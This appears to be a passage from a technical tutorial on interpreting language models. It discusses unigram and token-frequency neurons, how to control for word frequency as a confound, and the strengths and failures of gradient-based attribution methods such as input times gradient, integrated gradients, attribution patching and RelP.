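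Prepositions needed only 16 latents, compared with 34 for nouns and 60 for proper names. Bondielli and colleagues attribute the low number to English having few prepositions, which a small number of latents can cover word by word. If so, the low number isn't evidence that the model has a neater representation of prepositions. In the study's simple test sentences, the activity of the determiner latents didn't vary when the determiner was always "the", and varied only in sentences that alternated between "a", "an" and no determiner.

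### Neurons that fire on one word

Some components do respond to a single word. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five different random starting points and looked for neurons that fired on the same inputs in all of them. Only 1–5% of neurons met their threshold. The most common type was the unigram neuron, which fires almost only on one word or piece of a word. Most unigram neurons were in the first two layers, and many had near duplicates.

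To classify the neurons, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a neuron's activation a simple description could explain:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma_0^2 + \beta\,\sigma_1^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of tokens that fit the description, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are the variances of the activation on tokens that do and don't fit it, and $\sigma^2$ is the overall variance. If "the token is *on*" scores close to 1, a more elaborate description can explain little more of the variance. A lookup baseline applies the same idea to any neuron or latent by predicting its average activation for each token and measuring how much variation remains.

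A unigram neuron is still a valid feature, but it would be a mistake to describe a neuron for the word "court" as a neuron for law. Models may need unigram neurons because the same word can correspond to several tokens, depending on capital letters and whether a space comes first. Some duplicate neurons responded differently to these variants, so Gurnee and colleagues suggested that the neurons add information that the embedding lacks.

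Looking only at the current token can also miss a simple rule. Many neurons, most often in layers 4 to 6, fired depending on the previous token, for example after a comma. A list of current tokens would make their activity look contextual, although the previous token alone would predict it well.

### Does word identity disappear in later layers?

Word identity becomes harder to read in later layers but doesn't disappear, although researchers often expect those layers to represent meaning rather than individual words. Li and Subramani trained linear probes to identify a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked". Accuracy fell from 86% at layer 0 to 75% at the last layer in Llama-3-8B, and from 86% to 51% in BERT Base.

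This decline affects selectivity. For inflection in Llama-3-8B, selectivity rose from 4.1 points at layer 0 to 51.6 a quarter of the way through the model. Accuracy on the real labels rose by only about 6 points, from 91.2% to 97.1%. The rest of the increase came from control accuracy falling from about 87% to 46%. A reader who saw only the selectivity scores might think the model barely represented inflection at layer 0, even though most of the answers were already available from the embeddings.

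The decline is also uneven. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify the exact input token at each layer of several recent models. The probes did best in the early layers and much worse around the middle, then partly recovered before getting worse again near the end.

They also tested whether a model represents sentences as similar because they share words. Each test had an original sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reused many of the original's words but meant something different. A layer passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Failures were most common around the middle layers, where the token probes also did worst. Words can therefore still affect a representation even when a linear probe has difficulty identifying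 them.

Models trained to compare meanings passed almost every test in which the distractor changed a named entity. They did much worse when the distractor changed an attribute, such as a colour, or the relation between two objects. This weakness can affect other research that uses model activations to measure meaning. BERTScore, a popular automatic score for summaries, rated a distractor with heavy word overlap at least as highly as the real summary in 64% of cases.

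Shared words also affect experiments that change a model. Rizwan and colleagues edited individual facts in a model and then tested it on prompts about unrelated facts. The most likely next token changed for 57% of prompts that shared wording with the edited fact, compared with 49% of prompts that didn't. They recommend testing steering and other interventions on prompts that reuse the target's words but ask for different information.

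## When does word frequency explain the result?

A probe tested on new words can't rely on memorised labels, but the new words still differ in how common they are. Suppose a direction separates medical terms from everyday words. "Tachycardia" is much rarer than "table", so the direction may only track rarity. It would then classify most unseen medical terms correctly, and the mistake would show up only on words such as "archipelago", which are rare but not medical.

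Word frequencies are extremely uneven. According to Zipf's law, the word with frequency rank $r$ occurs roughly in proportion to

$$f(r) \propto \frac{1}{r}$$

so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. If a vocabulary of 50,000 words followed this rule exactly, the top 100 words would make up about 46% of all text and the rarer half of the vocabulary about 6%. Because the range is so wide, researchers usually work with logarithms. The Zipf scale is the base-10 logarithm of a word's occurrences per billion words. A word at 3 on this scale occurs about once per million words, and a word at 4 occurs ten times as often.

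### How frequency gets into a finding

Frequency matters partly because models represent common and rare words differently. Training adjusts a token's embedding only when the token appears in the text, so common tokens get far more updates. In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) followed the embeddings of Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B through 339 training checkpoints. They correlated the distances between words' embeddings with other measures of distance, such as the gap between the words' frequency ranks. In Pythia, the correlations with human similarity judgements and with parts of speech had mostly stopped improving after about 15% of training, while the correlation with frequency rank kept rising throughout.

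They also divided the 1,000 most common words into ten groups by frequency. Only the embeddings of the top 100 words lost all trace of their random starting positions. The researchers caution that the most common words also tend to be grammatical ones, such as "of", so they can't tell whether frequency or grammatical function causes these effects.

Word frequency also affects the model's output. A model with no useful context does best by giving each token a probability equal to its overall frequency, so a component that only makes the model less certain can shift its predictions towards common words.

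Even if the model treated all words alike, the choice of examples could still make frequency affect the result. A list of emotions will include "love" and "fear", while a contrasting list of minerals will include "feldspar". Any direction that separates the lists may be separating common words from rare ones.

### Token-frequency neurons

Some neurons seem to specialise in adjusting for frequency. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, first described these token-frequency neurons, mainly in the last layer of Pythia 410M, whose training text is public. They counted how often each token occurred in that text and turned the counts into a direction in the model's output scores:

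$$v_i = \log p_i - \text{mean}_j(\log p_j)$$

Here $p_i$ is the frequency of token $i$. Adding a positive multiple of $v$ to the scores raises common tokens and lowers rare ones.

They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed. If $l$ is the list of scores before this ablation and $l'$ the list after it, they next put back only the part of the change that lay along $v$:

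$$\tilde{l} = l' + \frac{(l - l') \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

If a neuron acts only by shifting the scores along $v$, this correction completely undoes the effect of ablating it. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons where the correction removed much of ablation's effect on the loss, and where ablation substantially changed the distance between the model's predictions and the overall token frequencies. They found such neurons in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B as well.

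Neuron 417 in layer 23, for example, moves the predictions towards the corpus frequencies when it becomes more active. This makes the model less confident, which raises the loss when its top prediction is right. The neuron suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, so from its output weights alone we would probably have guessed that it moves the predictions away from the corpus frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so moving towards the corpus frequencies means lowering their probabilities.

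Ablating such a neuron could lower a model's score on naming capital cities even though the neuron has nothing to do with geography. A comparison with random neurons wouldn't reveal this, because the neuron does affect the score more than most neurons do.

### How to control for frequency

The most direct control is to pair each word that has the concept with a word of similar frequency that lacks it, and discard words with no close match. This matching is easy to check, because the two groups should have nearly the same average frequency, but it can discard a lot of data.

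A dataset can control for word frequency by balancing common and rare words. For a study of repeated words, *When More Becomes Less* (2026) started with 261 candidate nouns, balanced across four groups: common and concrete, common and abstract, rare and concrete, and rare and abstract. A Zipf score of 5 separated common words from rare ones. For each model family, the researchers then kept only the words that the tokeniser encodes as a single token, which left between 182 and 258. Rare words are more likely to split into several tokens, so a filter like this can unbalance the groups, and it's worth checking them again afterwards.

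Regression keeps all the data. The researcher predicts the component's activation from log frequency and the concept together, and checks whether the concept still has an effect. But if activation rises steeply among very common words and is flat elsewhere, a straight line will miss part of the frequency effect, and that part may appear as an effect of the concept. Using separate frequency bands avoids assuming a straight line.

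Partial correlation is the simplest version of this. It measures how strongly a feature $x$ and a concept $y$ still correlate after removing what a straight line on frequency $z$ can predict about each:

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

In an invented example, a feature's activation correlates at 0.5 with whether a word is a legal term. The activation also correlates at 0.7 with the word's rarity, and being a legal term correlates at 0.6 with rarity. Then

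$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{0.5 - 0.7 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.49)(1 - 0.36)}} = \frac{0.08}{0.57} \approx 0.14$$

Most of the original correlation is gone. With 200 words, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.27, so we could hardly tell whether any correlation remained.

Errors in the frequency counts make this worse, because controlling for a noisy measure of frequency removes only part of its influence, and the remainder can look like a real effect of the concept. Suppose the counts came from newspapers but the model was trained on web text, and accurate counts would have given correlations of 0.75 and 0.65 instead of 0.7 and 0.6. With the accurate counts, the partial correlation would be only 0.02.

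### Frequency as a rival predictor

A researcher can also test how well frequency alone predicts the result, besides subtracting it. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (Momen and Zarrieß, 2026) does this for surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a word in its context. Earlier work had found that people tend to rate metaphors as more novel when the words have higher surprisal.

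Across 15,155 metaphorical words, novelty correlated at 0.66 with the word's rarity in general English and at 0.63 with its rarity in Pythia's training data. Surprisal from the fully trained Pythia-70M, the smallest model, correlated with novelty at only 0.45, and the correlation was weaker for larger models. The highest correlation between surprisal and novelty, 0.62, came from Pythia-70M after just 128 training steps. At that point, surprisal was almost the same measurement as rarity in the training data, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two.

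For the fully trained Pythia-70M, surprisal correlated at about 0.60 with rarity. The rounded figures give a partial correlation with novelty of about 0.12, so surprisal would add little to what word frequency already provides. Momen and Zarrieß suggest that small or barely trained models may match the human ratings better simply because their surprisal is closer to frequency. They don't conclude that larger models predict words badly.

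The same question arises for facts. Models often seem to retrieve facts almost linearly. Multiplying the activation for "France" by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed vector gives roughly the output that the model produces when asked for France's capital. These maps work far better for some relations than others. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) studied 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B and measured faithfulness, the share of cases in which the map's top token matched the model's own. Faithfulness was 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father.

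The training data for OLMo is public, so they could count how many documents mentioned each subject ("France"), each object ("Paris") and both together. They also built a predictor of their own, the entity lens. It estimates how an entity's activation affects what the model writes after a neutral prompt such as "France is known for". The researchers then checked how highly the lens ranked the answer that the model gives when asked about the actual relation. These are the correlations with faithfulness across the 28 relations:

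| Predictor | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Documents that mention the subject | 0.14 |
| Documents that mention both | 0.46 |
| Documents that mention the object | 0.57 |
| Entity lens | 0.74 |

The lens did better than any of the counts, although it uses no information about the relation. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a relation is easy to read off linearly when the subject alone already suggests the answer.

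They checked whether common answers could explain the lens's success, but they measured commonness by the probability the model gives each answer after short generic prompts. That measure barely correlated with faithfulness (−0.11), so removing its effect changed little. They did not remove the effect of object frequency in the training data, which correlated with faithfulness at 0.57.

Even so, object frequency as measured can't account for all of the lens's success. A third variable fully explains a correlation between two others only if the product of its correlations with them equals that correlation. Neither can exceed 1, so each must be at least as large as the correlation to be explained, and object frequency's correlation of 0.57 is smaller than the lens's 0.74. By the formula above, the lens's partial correlation would be at least 0.56, however closely the lens tracked object frequency.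 But 28 relations is a small sample, and the counts are noisy because they include only literal name matches and miss aliases.

Another baseline needs less compute than the entity lens. It converts the subject's activation directly into token scores, as if the activation came from the last layer. In two of the seven models tested, it predicted faithfulness better than either version of the entity lens.

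A map can also look faithful without having learned anything about the subject if one answer is common. When the model was asked where a person studied, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that always produced "University" would have a faithfulness of 59%, the same as the fitted map.

An earlier paper, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025), found stronger links with frequency. It measured how often an edit based on the linear map changed the model's answer as intended. This success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object occurred together, 0.66 with subject frequency and 0.59 with object frequency. Good linear maps tended to appear once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 to 4,000 times, depending on the model. Merullo and colleagues could also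 use the model's representations to estimate how often terms had appeared in training.

The two studies differ on which count matters most, but they used different models and measured the quality of a map differently. The newer ranking is also uncertain because, with 28 relations, the 95% confidence interval around 0.57 runs from roughly 0.25 to 0.78, which includes the 0.46 for documents that mention both.

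### Findings that survived

Language models' accuracy on grammar tests falls only slightly when the sentences use rare words. The standard test gives a model pairs such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book", and checks whether it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt the test's 67 kinds of pairs with words from three frequency ranges, the lowest around 1.2 to 2.2 on the Zipf scale. Rarer words made the sentences much less probable, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points from the most common range to the rarest in the seven base models.

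The design works because both sentences in a pair contain nearly the same words, so most of the effect of frequency cancels out. With rare words, the models' accuracy fell by more than the average when they had to know something about a particular word, such as whether a verb can be passive, but it barely changed on agreement between words, as in "this book".

Studies of SAEs often control for how often a latent fires, but this doesn't control for word frequency. A latent for "the" fires often because the word is common, while a latent for all plural nouns may fire just as often even though most of the individual nouns are rare.

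Zhang and Wang used this control to check their finding that the latents contributing most to the total activation are harder to interpret. They gave a language model a latent's description and asked it to rank three passages by how strongly the latent would fire. The quarter of latents that contributed most scored 1.59 percentage points lower than the rest. These latents also fired more often, so Zhang and Wang matched each one with another from the same SAE whose firing-frequency rank was within ten percentile points. The matching kept about 70% of the top quarter and removed most of the difference in firing frequency. The gap in scores was then 2.07 points (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 3.07). Firing frequency therefore doesn't explain the gap, although a difference in the kinds of words the latents respond to still might.

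In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) used balancing to test whether a model's activations reveal when it learned something. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on facts about 16,000 famous people, one group after another, and replaced every name with a random alias so that a person's fame gave no clue. Each person also had the same number of training examples, so the early and late groups didn't differ in frequency. With six groups, a probe could tell the first from the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people left out of the probe's training data.

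The probe might have been detecting something simpler, such as larger activations or more confident predictions for recent material. To test this in a version with two groups, the researchers binned the examples jointly by six statistics of the activations and discarded examples until both groups were equally common in every bin. They then did the same with seven statistics of the output scores. Discarding data can hurt a probe by itself, so they also trained probes on random subsets of the same size. Balancing lowered accuracy more than random removal did at only two of the last ten token positions.

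But frequency also affects where activations fall along this direction. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained on one group for 15 passes through the data instead of 5, its activations moved further towards the "recent" end. In ordinary training data, some people appear far more often than others, so a probe along this direction could label frequently mentioned people as recent even when they aren't.

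### Is frequency a confound or part of the mechanism?

All of these controls treat frequency as a nuisance, which is wrong if the model uses it. For example, a model might decline to answer questions about obscure people and recognise them by how rare their names are. One of its features is active for rare names and triggers the refusal. If we compare only equally rare names, the feature and the refusals will hardly correlate, because we have held rarity constant. It would be a mistake to conclude that the feature plays no part.

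Partial correlation can't show whether the model uses word frequency or frequency is a confound that merely accompanies the concept, because the three correlations it is calculated from can be the same in both cases. The linear relation maps have a similar ambiguity. Models may form good maps for common facts because those facts appeared more often in the training data, in which case frequency is part of the explanation.

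Interventions can separate the two possibilities because they predict different results:

| Intervention | If frequency only accompanies the concept | If the model uses frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with a rarer one of the same kind | Behaviour stays much the same | Behaviour changes |
| Shift activations along a direction for frequency | Little more effect than a random direction | Behaviour changes |
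| Ablate the component, then restore the frequency direction in the output | Most of the damage remains | Much of the damage disappears, if the component acts on output frequency |

Stolfo and colleagues used the third intervention and found that restoring the frequency direction removed much of the neurons' effect. This is good evidence that these neurons work by adjusting for frequency. A researcher who had routinely removed that direction first would have missed much of what the neurons do.

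In contrast, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found evidence that models copy rare and common tokens in the same way, even though the circuits found for them differ. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, as in Huang's test of attention heads. The researchers drew tokens from four frequency bands, plus a mixed sample, and searched for circuits separately in each. Three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits. The circuits had different connections in different bands, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger.

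The researchers then tested each circuit on all the bands. Connections that the search found in only one band generally helped in the others too. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from one band could also replace those from another. The model therefore seems to copy rare and common tokens in the same way, and the apparent differences came from the search, which had to select from many connections with similar functions.

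A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a token under one cue and recall a memorised answer under another, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for the two rules. The same test detected the difference in these models. It could still miss very small differences, or differences between features inside a single component.

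## What does input times gradient measure, and where does it fail?

A researcher who proposes a compute-intensive attribution method needs to show that it does better than one that takes little compute. The usual baseline is input times gradient, which multiplies an input's value by its gradient to estimate how the output would change without that input. The estimate is exact for some networks and badly wrong for others.

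### A straight-line estimate

Suppose a network computes $f(x)$ from the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and we want to know what the output would be at some reference input $x'$. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the network with the linear function that matches its value and slope at $x$:

$$f(x') \approx f(x) + \sum_i (x'_i - x_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Setting the reference input to zero and rearranging gives

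$$f(x) - f(0) \approx \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each term in this sum is one input's score. It estimates how much the output would fall if we set that input to zero, assuming the output keeps changing at its current rate until the input reaches zero.

To score a token in a language model, we add up the scores of all the dimensions of its embedding:

$$s_t = \sum_d e_{t,d}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{t,d}}$$

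If a token had the two-dimensional embedding $(2, -1)$ and the gradient were $(0.5, 0.3)$, its score would be $1.0 - 0.3 = 0.7$.

For a linear function the estimate is exact, because the slope never changes. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two investments whose total value in ten years is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. Someone puts \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would earn far more in the second, which makes the gradient useful for deciding what to change. Input times gradient measures what each input contributed, here \$105,000 and \$10,000, so most of the final capital came from the first.

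### ReLU networks without biases

The estimate can also be exact for a whole ReLU network. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so for any given $x$, each unit is either on or off. With that pattern fixed, the network is a linear function plus a constant. If the network has no biases, the constant is zero and the scores sum exactly to the output.

Euler's theorem gives the same result and will also explain some of the failures. If multiplying all the inputs by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^k$, then

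$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} = k\,f(x)$$

Doubling the inputs of a bias-free ReLU network doubles its output, so $k = 1$.

Biases can make input times gradient misstate an input's contribution. The function $\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ outputs 0.1 at $x = 1.1$ and 0 at $x = 0$, so the input contributed 0.1. But the gradient at $x = 1.1$ is 1, so the score is 1.1, eleven times the actual contribution.

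### Elaborate methods that give the same scores

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. Each unit passes its share of the output to the units below it, in proportion to how much each contributed to its activation. A common version, ε-LRP, adds a small number to the denominators to avoid dividing by values close to zero. DeepLIFT also works backwards, but distributes the difference between the output and the output for a reference input.

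Ancona and colleagues proved that both methods are forms of input times gradient with a modified gradient. They differ only in the slope they use for each activation function $\varphi$, where $z$ is the function's input and $z'$ is its value for the reference input:

| Method | Slope used for each activation function |
|---|---|
| Input times gradient | $\varphi'(z)$ |
| ε-LRP | $\varphi(z)/z$ |
| DeepLIFT | $(\varphi(z) - \varphi(z'))/(z - z')$ |

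For a ReLU, $\varphi(z)/z$ equals the slope, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. So in a ReLU network, ε-LRP gives the same scores as input times gradient. If the network also has no biases and the reference input is zero, every $z'$ is zero and DeepLIFT gives these scores too. So does integrated gradients, which averages the gradient between zero and $x$, because the gradient is constant there.

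This is why input times gradient became a natural baseline. On a ReLU network, ε-LRP produces the same heatmap as input times gradient, so a convincing heatmap is no evidence that ε-LRP is better. The two methods also have the same weaknesses. For example, bright pixels tend to show up in the heatmap even when the weights are random. To show that a more elaborate method is worth using, a researcher has to test it on a network where its scores differ from those from input times gradient.

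Some trained networks are no use for comparing attribution methods, because all the methods give the same results on them. This is true of linear models, and Ancona and colleagues found it was also true of a shallow network that classified film reviews. That network came close to simply adding up the effects of separate words.

Where the methods differ, ε-LRP can be worse than input times gradient. ε-LRP replaces the slope of the activation function with the ratio $\varphi(z)/z$. A sigmoid unit outputs about 0.5 when its input is close to zero, so this ratio can be far larger than the slope. At $z = 0.01$, the slope is 0.25, but the ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP didn't produce meaningful scores in networks with sigmoid units.

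### Saturation

Input times gradient uses only the slope at the actual input, so it fails when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Suppose a function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so input times gradient is also 0, even though increasing the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

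They proposed integrated gradients as a solution. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference input to the real one:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that average by 2 gives the right answer, 1. In general, the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

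DeepLIFT also handles this example correctly. Between the reference input and the real one, the input to the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so DeepLIFT uses a slope of 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues also credited LRP with avoiding the problem, but this can't be true of ε-LRP, which gives the same scores as input times gradient in a ReLU network.

Saturation is common in real networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) gave an image classifier 30 random photographs, gradually brightening each from black to normal. The probability of the top label levelled off in every case, usually by about 20% of normal brightness. The raw scores levelled off too, so the effect wasn't only due to converting scores into probabilities, which compresses them near 1.

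In one photograph of a camera, most of the pixels with large gradients were above or to the left of the camera. Blacking out those areas slightly raised the probability of the label "reflex camera", from 0.994 to 0.997, so those areas can't have been important evidence for it. The researchers suspect that gradients shrink once a network has learned a feature well. If so, the most reliable evidence could get some of the lowest scores.

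### Products

Networks also multiply activations together, and here the scores can be too large. Take $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(2, 3)$, where the output is 6. The gradient is $(3, 2)$, so the scores are

$$2 \times 3 = 6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 3 \times 2 = 6$$

The two scores of 6 sum to 12, twice the output, so they can't both be shares of it. Each score does correctly measure how much the output falls when that input alone is set to zero.

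Doubling both inputs multiplies this output by four, so $k = 2$ in Euler's theorem and the input-times-gradient scores always sum to twice the output. Halving the gradient wherever it passes through a product gives scores of 3 and 3, which sum to the output. Integrated gradients from zero gives the same scores, because the gradient grows linearly from zero and its average is half its final value.

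The error grows with depth. Many recent language models have gated feed-forward layers, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the layer's activation function is held constant, each gated layer on a path doubles the path's score, so ten of them would multiply it by 1,024.

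With more than two factors, there is more to divide up. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, imagine a classifier for study rooms that computes

$$3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}$$

where each variable is 1 if the object is present. With all three present the output is 5. Input times gradient gives 5 to the book, 2 to the desk and 2 to the lamp, a total of 9, because it counts the joint effect of 2 once for each object. Integrated gradients from zero divides the joint effect equally, so the book gets $3\tfrac{2}{3}$ and the others get $\tfrac{2}{3}$ each.

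Deng and colleagues argue that a faithful method should divide each joint effect exactly once, and only among the variables involved. This requirement doesn't determine a unique answer. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values, which average over every order in which the inputs could be added, give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, describe the choice as somewhat subjective.

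### Attribution patching

The same estimate works for components inside the network. Activation patching, which is ablation with a value copied from another prompt, needs a separate run to measure each component's effect on the output. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all these effects at once from the gradient:

$$\Delta m \approx \sum_d (a^{\text{new}}_d - a_d)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_d}$$

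Here $a$ is the component's activation on the current prompt, $a^{\text{new}}$ is its activation on the other prompt, and $m$ is the output measure. If $a^{\text{new}}$ is zero, the result is input times gradient with a minus sign, because it estimates the change from removing the component rather than the component's contribution.

Nanda's example uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In the other version Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The procedure is:

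1. Run the model on the first prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the second prompt, save every activation, and compute the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".
3. Run one backward pass from that difference to get its gradient with respect to every activation in the second run.
4. For each component, subtract its second activation from its first, multiply by the gradient and add up the dimensions.

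The last step needs no further runs of the model, regardless of the number of components. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads, patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda estimates that attribution patching takes about as much computation as four runs. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy apply attribution patching to the connections between components, also with two forward passes and one backward pass.

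Scores add within a layer, so an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Scores for heads in different layers can't be added this way, because the later head's activation depends partly on the earlier head's.

The straight-line estimate works best for small changes. Nanda found that in GPT-2 small it worked well for the outputs of individual heads but badly for the whole residual stream and the first feed-forward layer. This is partly because of normalisation, which divides the stream by a measure of its size. Doubling the stream just before the final normalisation leaves the output unchanged, so $k = 0$ in Euler's theorem. Input times gradient would therefore score the whole stream at that point as practically zero, even though the output depends entirely on it.

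Attention can also saturate. When a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change to its inputs hardly moves that weight, although a large change could move it to another token. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss important components, and proposed a corrected version. They recommend using the scores to choose which components to test with real patching. Missed components then matter more than false alarms, because real patching will expose a false alarm but won't be run on components the scores have ruled out.

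The approximation error occasionally helps. In GPT-2 small, some later heads compensate when an earlier head is ablated. Nanda notes that a linear estimate is likely to flag such a head anyway, because it doesn't capture the compensation correctly. The estimate then poorly predicts the effect of patching but still identifies a component that matters.

### RelP

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, repair several of these problems by changing the backward pass. RelP, short for relevance patching, keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with one calculated by LRP rules. For transformers, the main rules are:

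| Operation | What RelP does in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Treats the number it divides by as a constant |
| Attention | Treats the attention weights as constants |
| Smooth activation function, such as $\text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$ | Treats $\sigma(z)$ as a constant |
| Product of two activations | Halves the gradient |

The forward pass stays the same. For example, SiLU at $z = 2$ still outputs 1.76. Its true slope there is 1.09, so input times gradient gives 2.18. With $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ held constant, the slope is 0.88 and the score is 1.76, which exactly matches the output.

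Arora and colleagues developed the method at the same time and used it to trace circuits of neurons. They prove that the scores satisfy completeness. After RelP freezes the other operations, only the products are non-linear, and halving corrects for them. RelP needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients used ten.

The proof covers a reference input of zero in a network without biases. With a second prompt as the reference, halving isn't exact. For $f = x_1 x_2$, moving from the reference $(1, 1)$ to the input $(2, 3)$ raises the output from 1 to 6, a change of 5. Multiplying the gradient at $(2, 3)$ by the change in input gives 7, halving that gives 3.5, and integrated gradients gives exactly 5.

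RelP doesn't solve saturation in general, either. In $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the ReLU is off, and holding it off still gives a score of 0.

RelP freezes the attention weights, so it assigns no importance to a head that matters only because it changes where a later head attends. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report smaller improvements for attention outputs than for feed-forward layers and the residual stream, and suggest that better rules for attention might help.

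Someone also has to choose the rules for each architecture, and the choice can change the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to LRP because two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions. SiLU is itself a product, $z$ times $\sigma(z)$. If we treated it as a product and halved its gradient, the score at $z = 2$ would be 1.09 instead of 1.76, even though the network would compute the same function.

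### Choices that change the result

Input times gradient implicitly uses a fixed reference input of zero. In an image where zero means black, black pixels always score zero, even if the network relies on a dark area. In a language model, an all-zero embedding doesn't correspond to any token. Sundararajan and colleagues defend using the zero embedding, arguing that unimportant words tend to end up with small embeddings during training. If a second prompt is the reference instead, the scores measure only what differs between the two prompts. This is useful for studying how a model picks the right name, but parts of the model that work the same way on both prompts, such as those that detect that a name should come next, will get scores near zero.

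The sign of a score shows whether an input raised or lowered the output. Taking absolute values discards that information, so Ancona and colleagues left ordinary saliency maps, which use the absolute gradient, out of their comparison.

Input times gradient gives one product for each dimension of a word's embedding, and the word can be scored by the sum of these products or by the length of the vector they form. If two dimensions score +5 and −5, the sum is 0 and the length is about 7.1. The sum is the right choice for estimating the effect of removing the word, because the two parts cancel. The length reflects both opposing effects, but lengths can't be negative and don't add up to the output.

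Finally, the scores depend on which output the researcher explains. If a model is choosing between two answers and gives one of them probability $p$, the slope of $p$ with respect to the difference between their raw scores is

$$p(1 - p)$$

The slope of the probability $p$ with respect to its logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. Within a single prompt, this factor scales all the scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. But in an average over many prompts, those where the model is unsure count up to 25 times as much as those where it is confident. The log-probability also saturates, with a slope of $1 - p$.

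*How to use and interpret activation patching* favours the difference between the two answers' raw scores. Most patching effects are roughly additive on that scale, and a component that raises both scores equally doesn't change the difference. Accuracy can't be used with gradients because it stays constant until the model's answer changes.

### Counting the passes

These are the passes needed for one input, or for one pair of prompts in the patching methods:

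| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, ε-LRP | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients with $m$ steps | $m$ | $m$ |
| Removing each of $N$ inputs in turn | $N + 1$ | 0 |
| Activation patching of $N$ components | $N + 2$ | 0 |
| Attribution patching, RelP | 2 | 1 |
| RelP with zero as the reference | 1 | 1 |

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so input times gradient takes about as much as three forward passes, and integrated gradients with 100 steps takes about as much as 300. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores within 5% of the right total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Removing each word in turn takes about one forward pass per word, so for a short prompt it can take less computation than integrated gradients.

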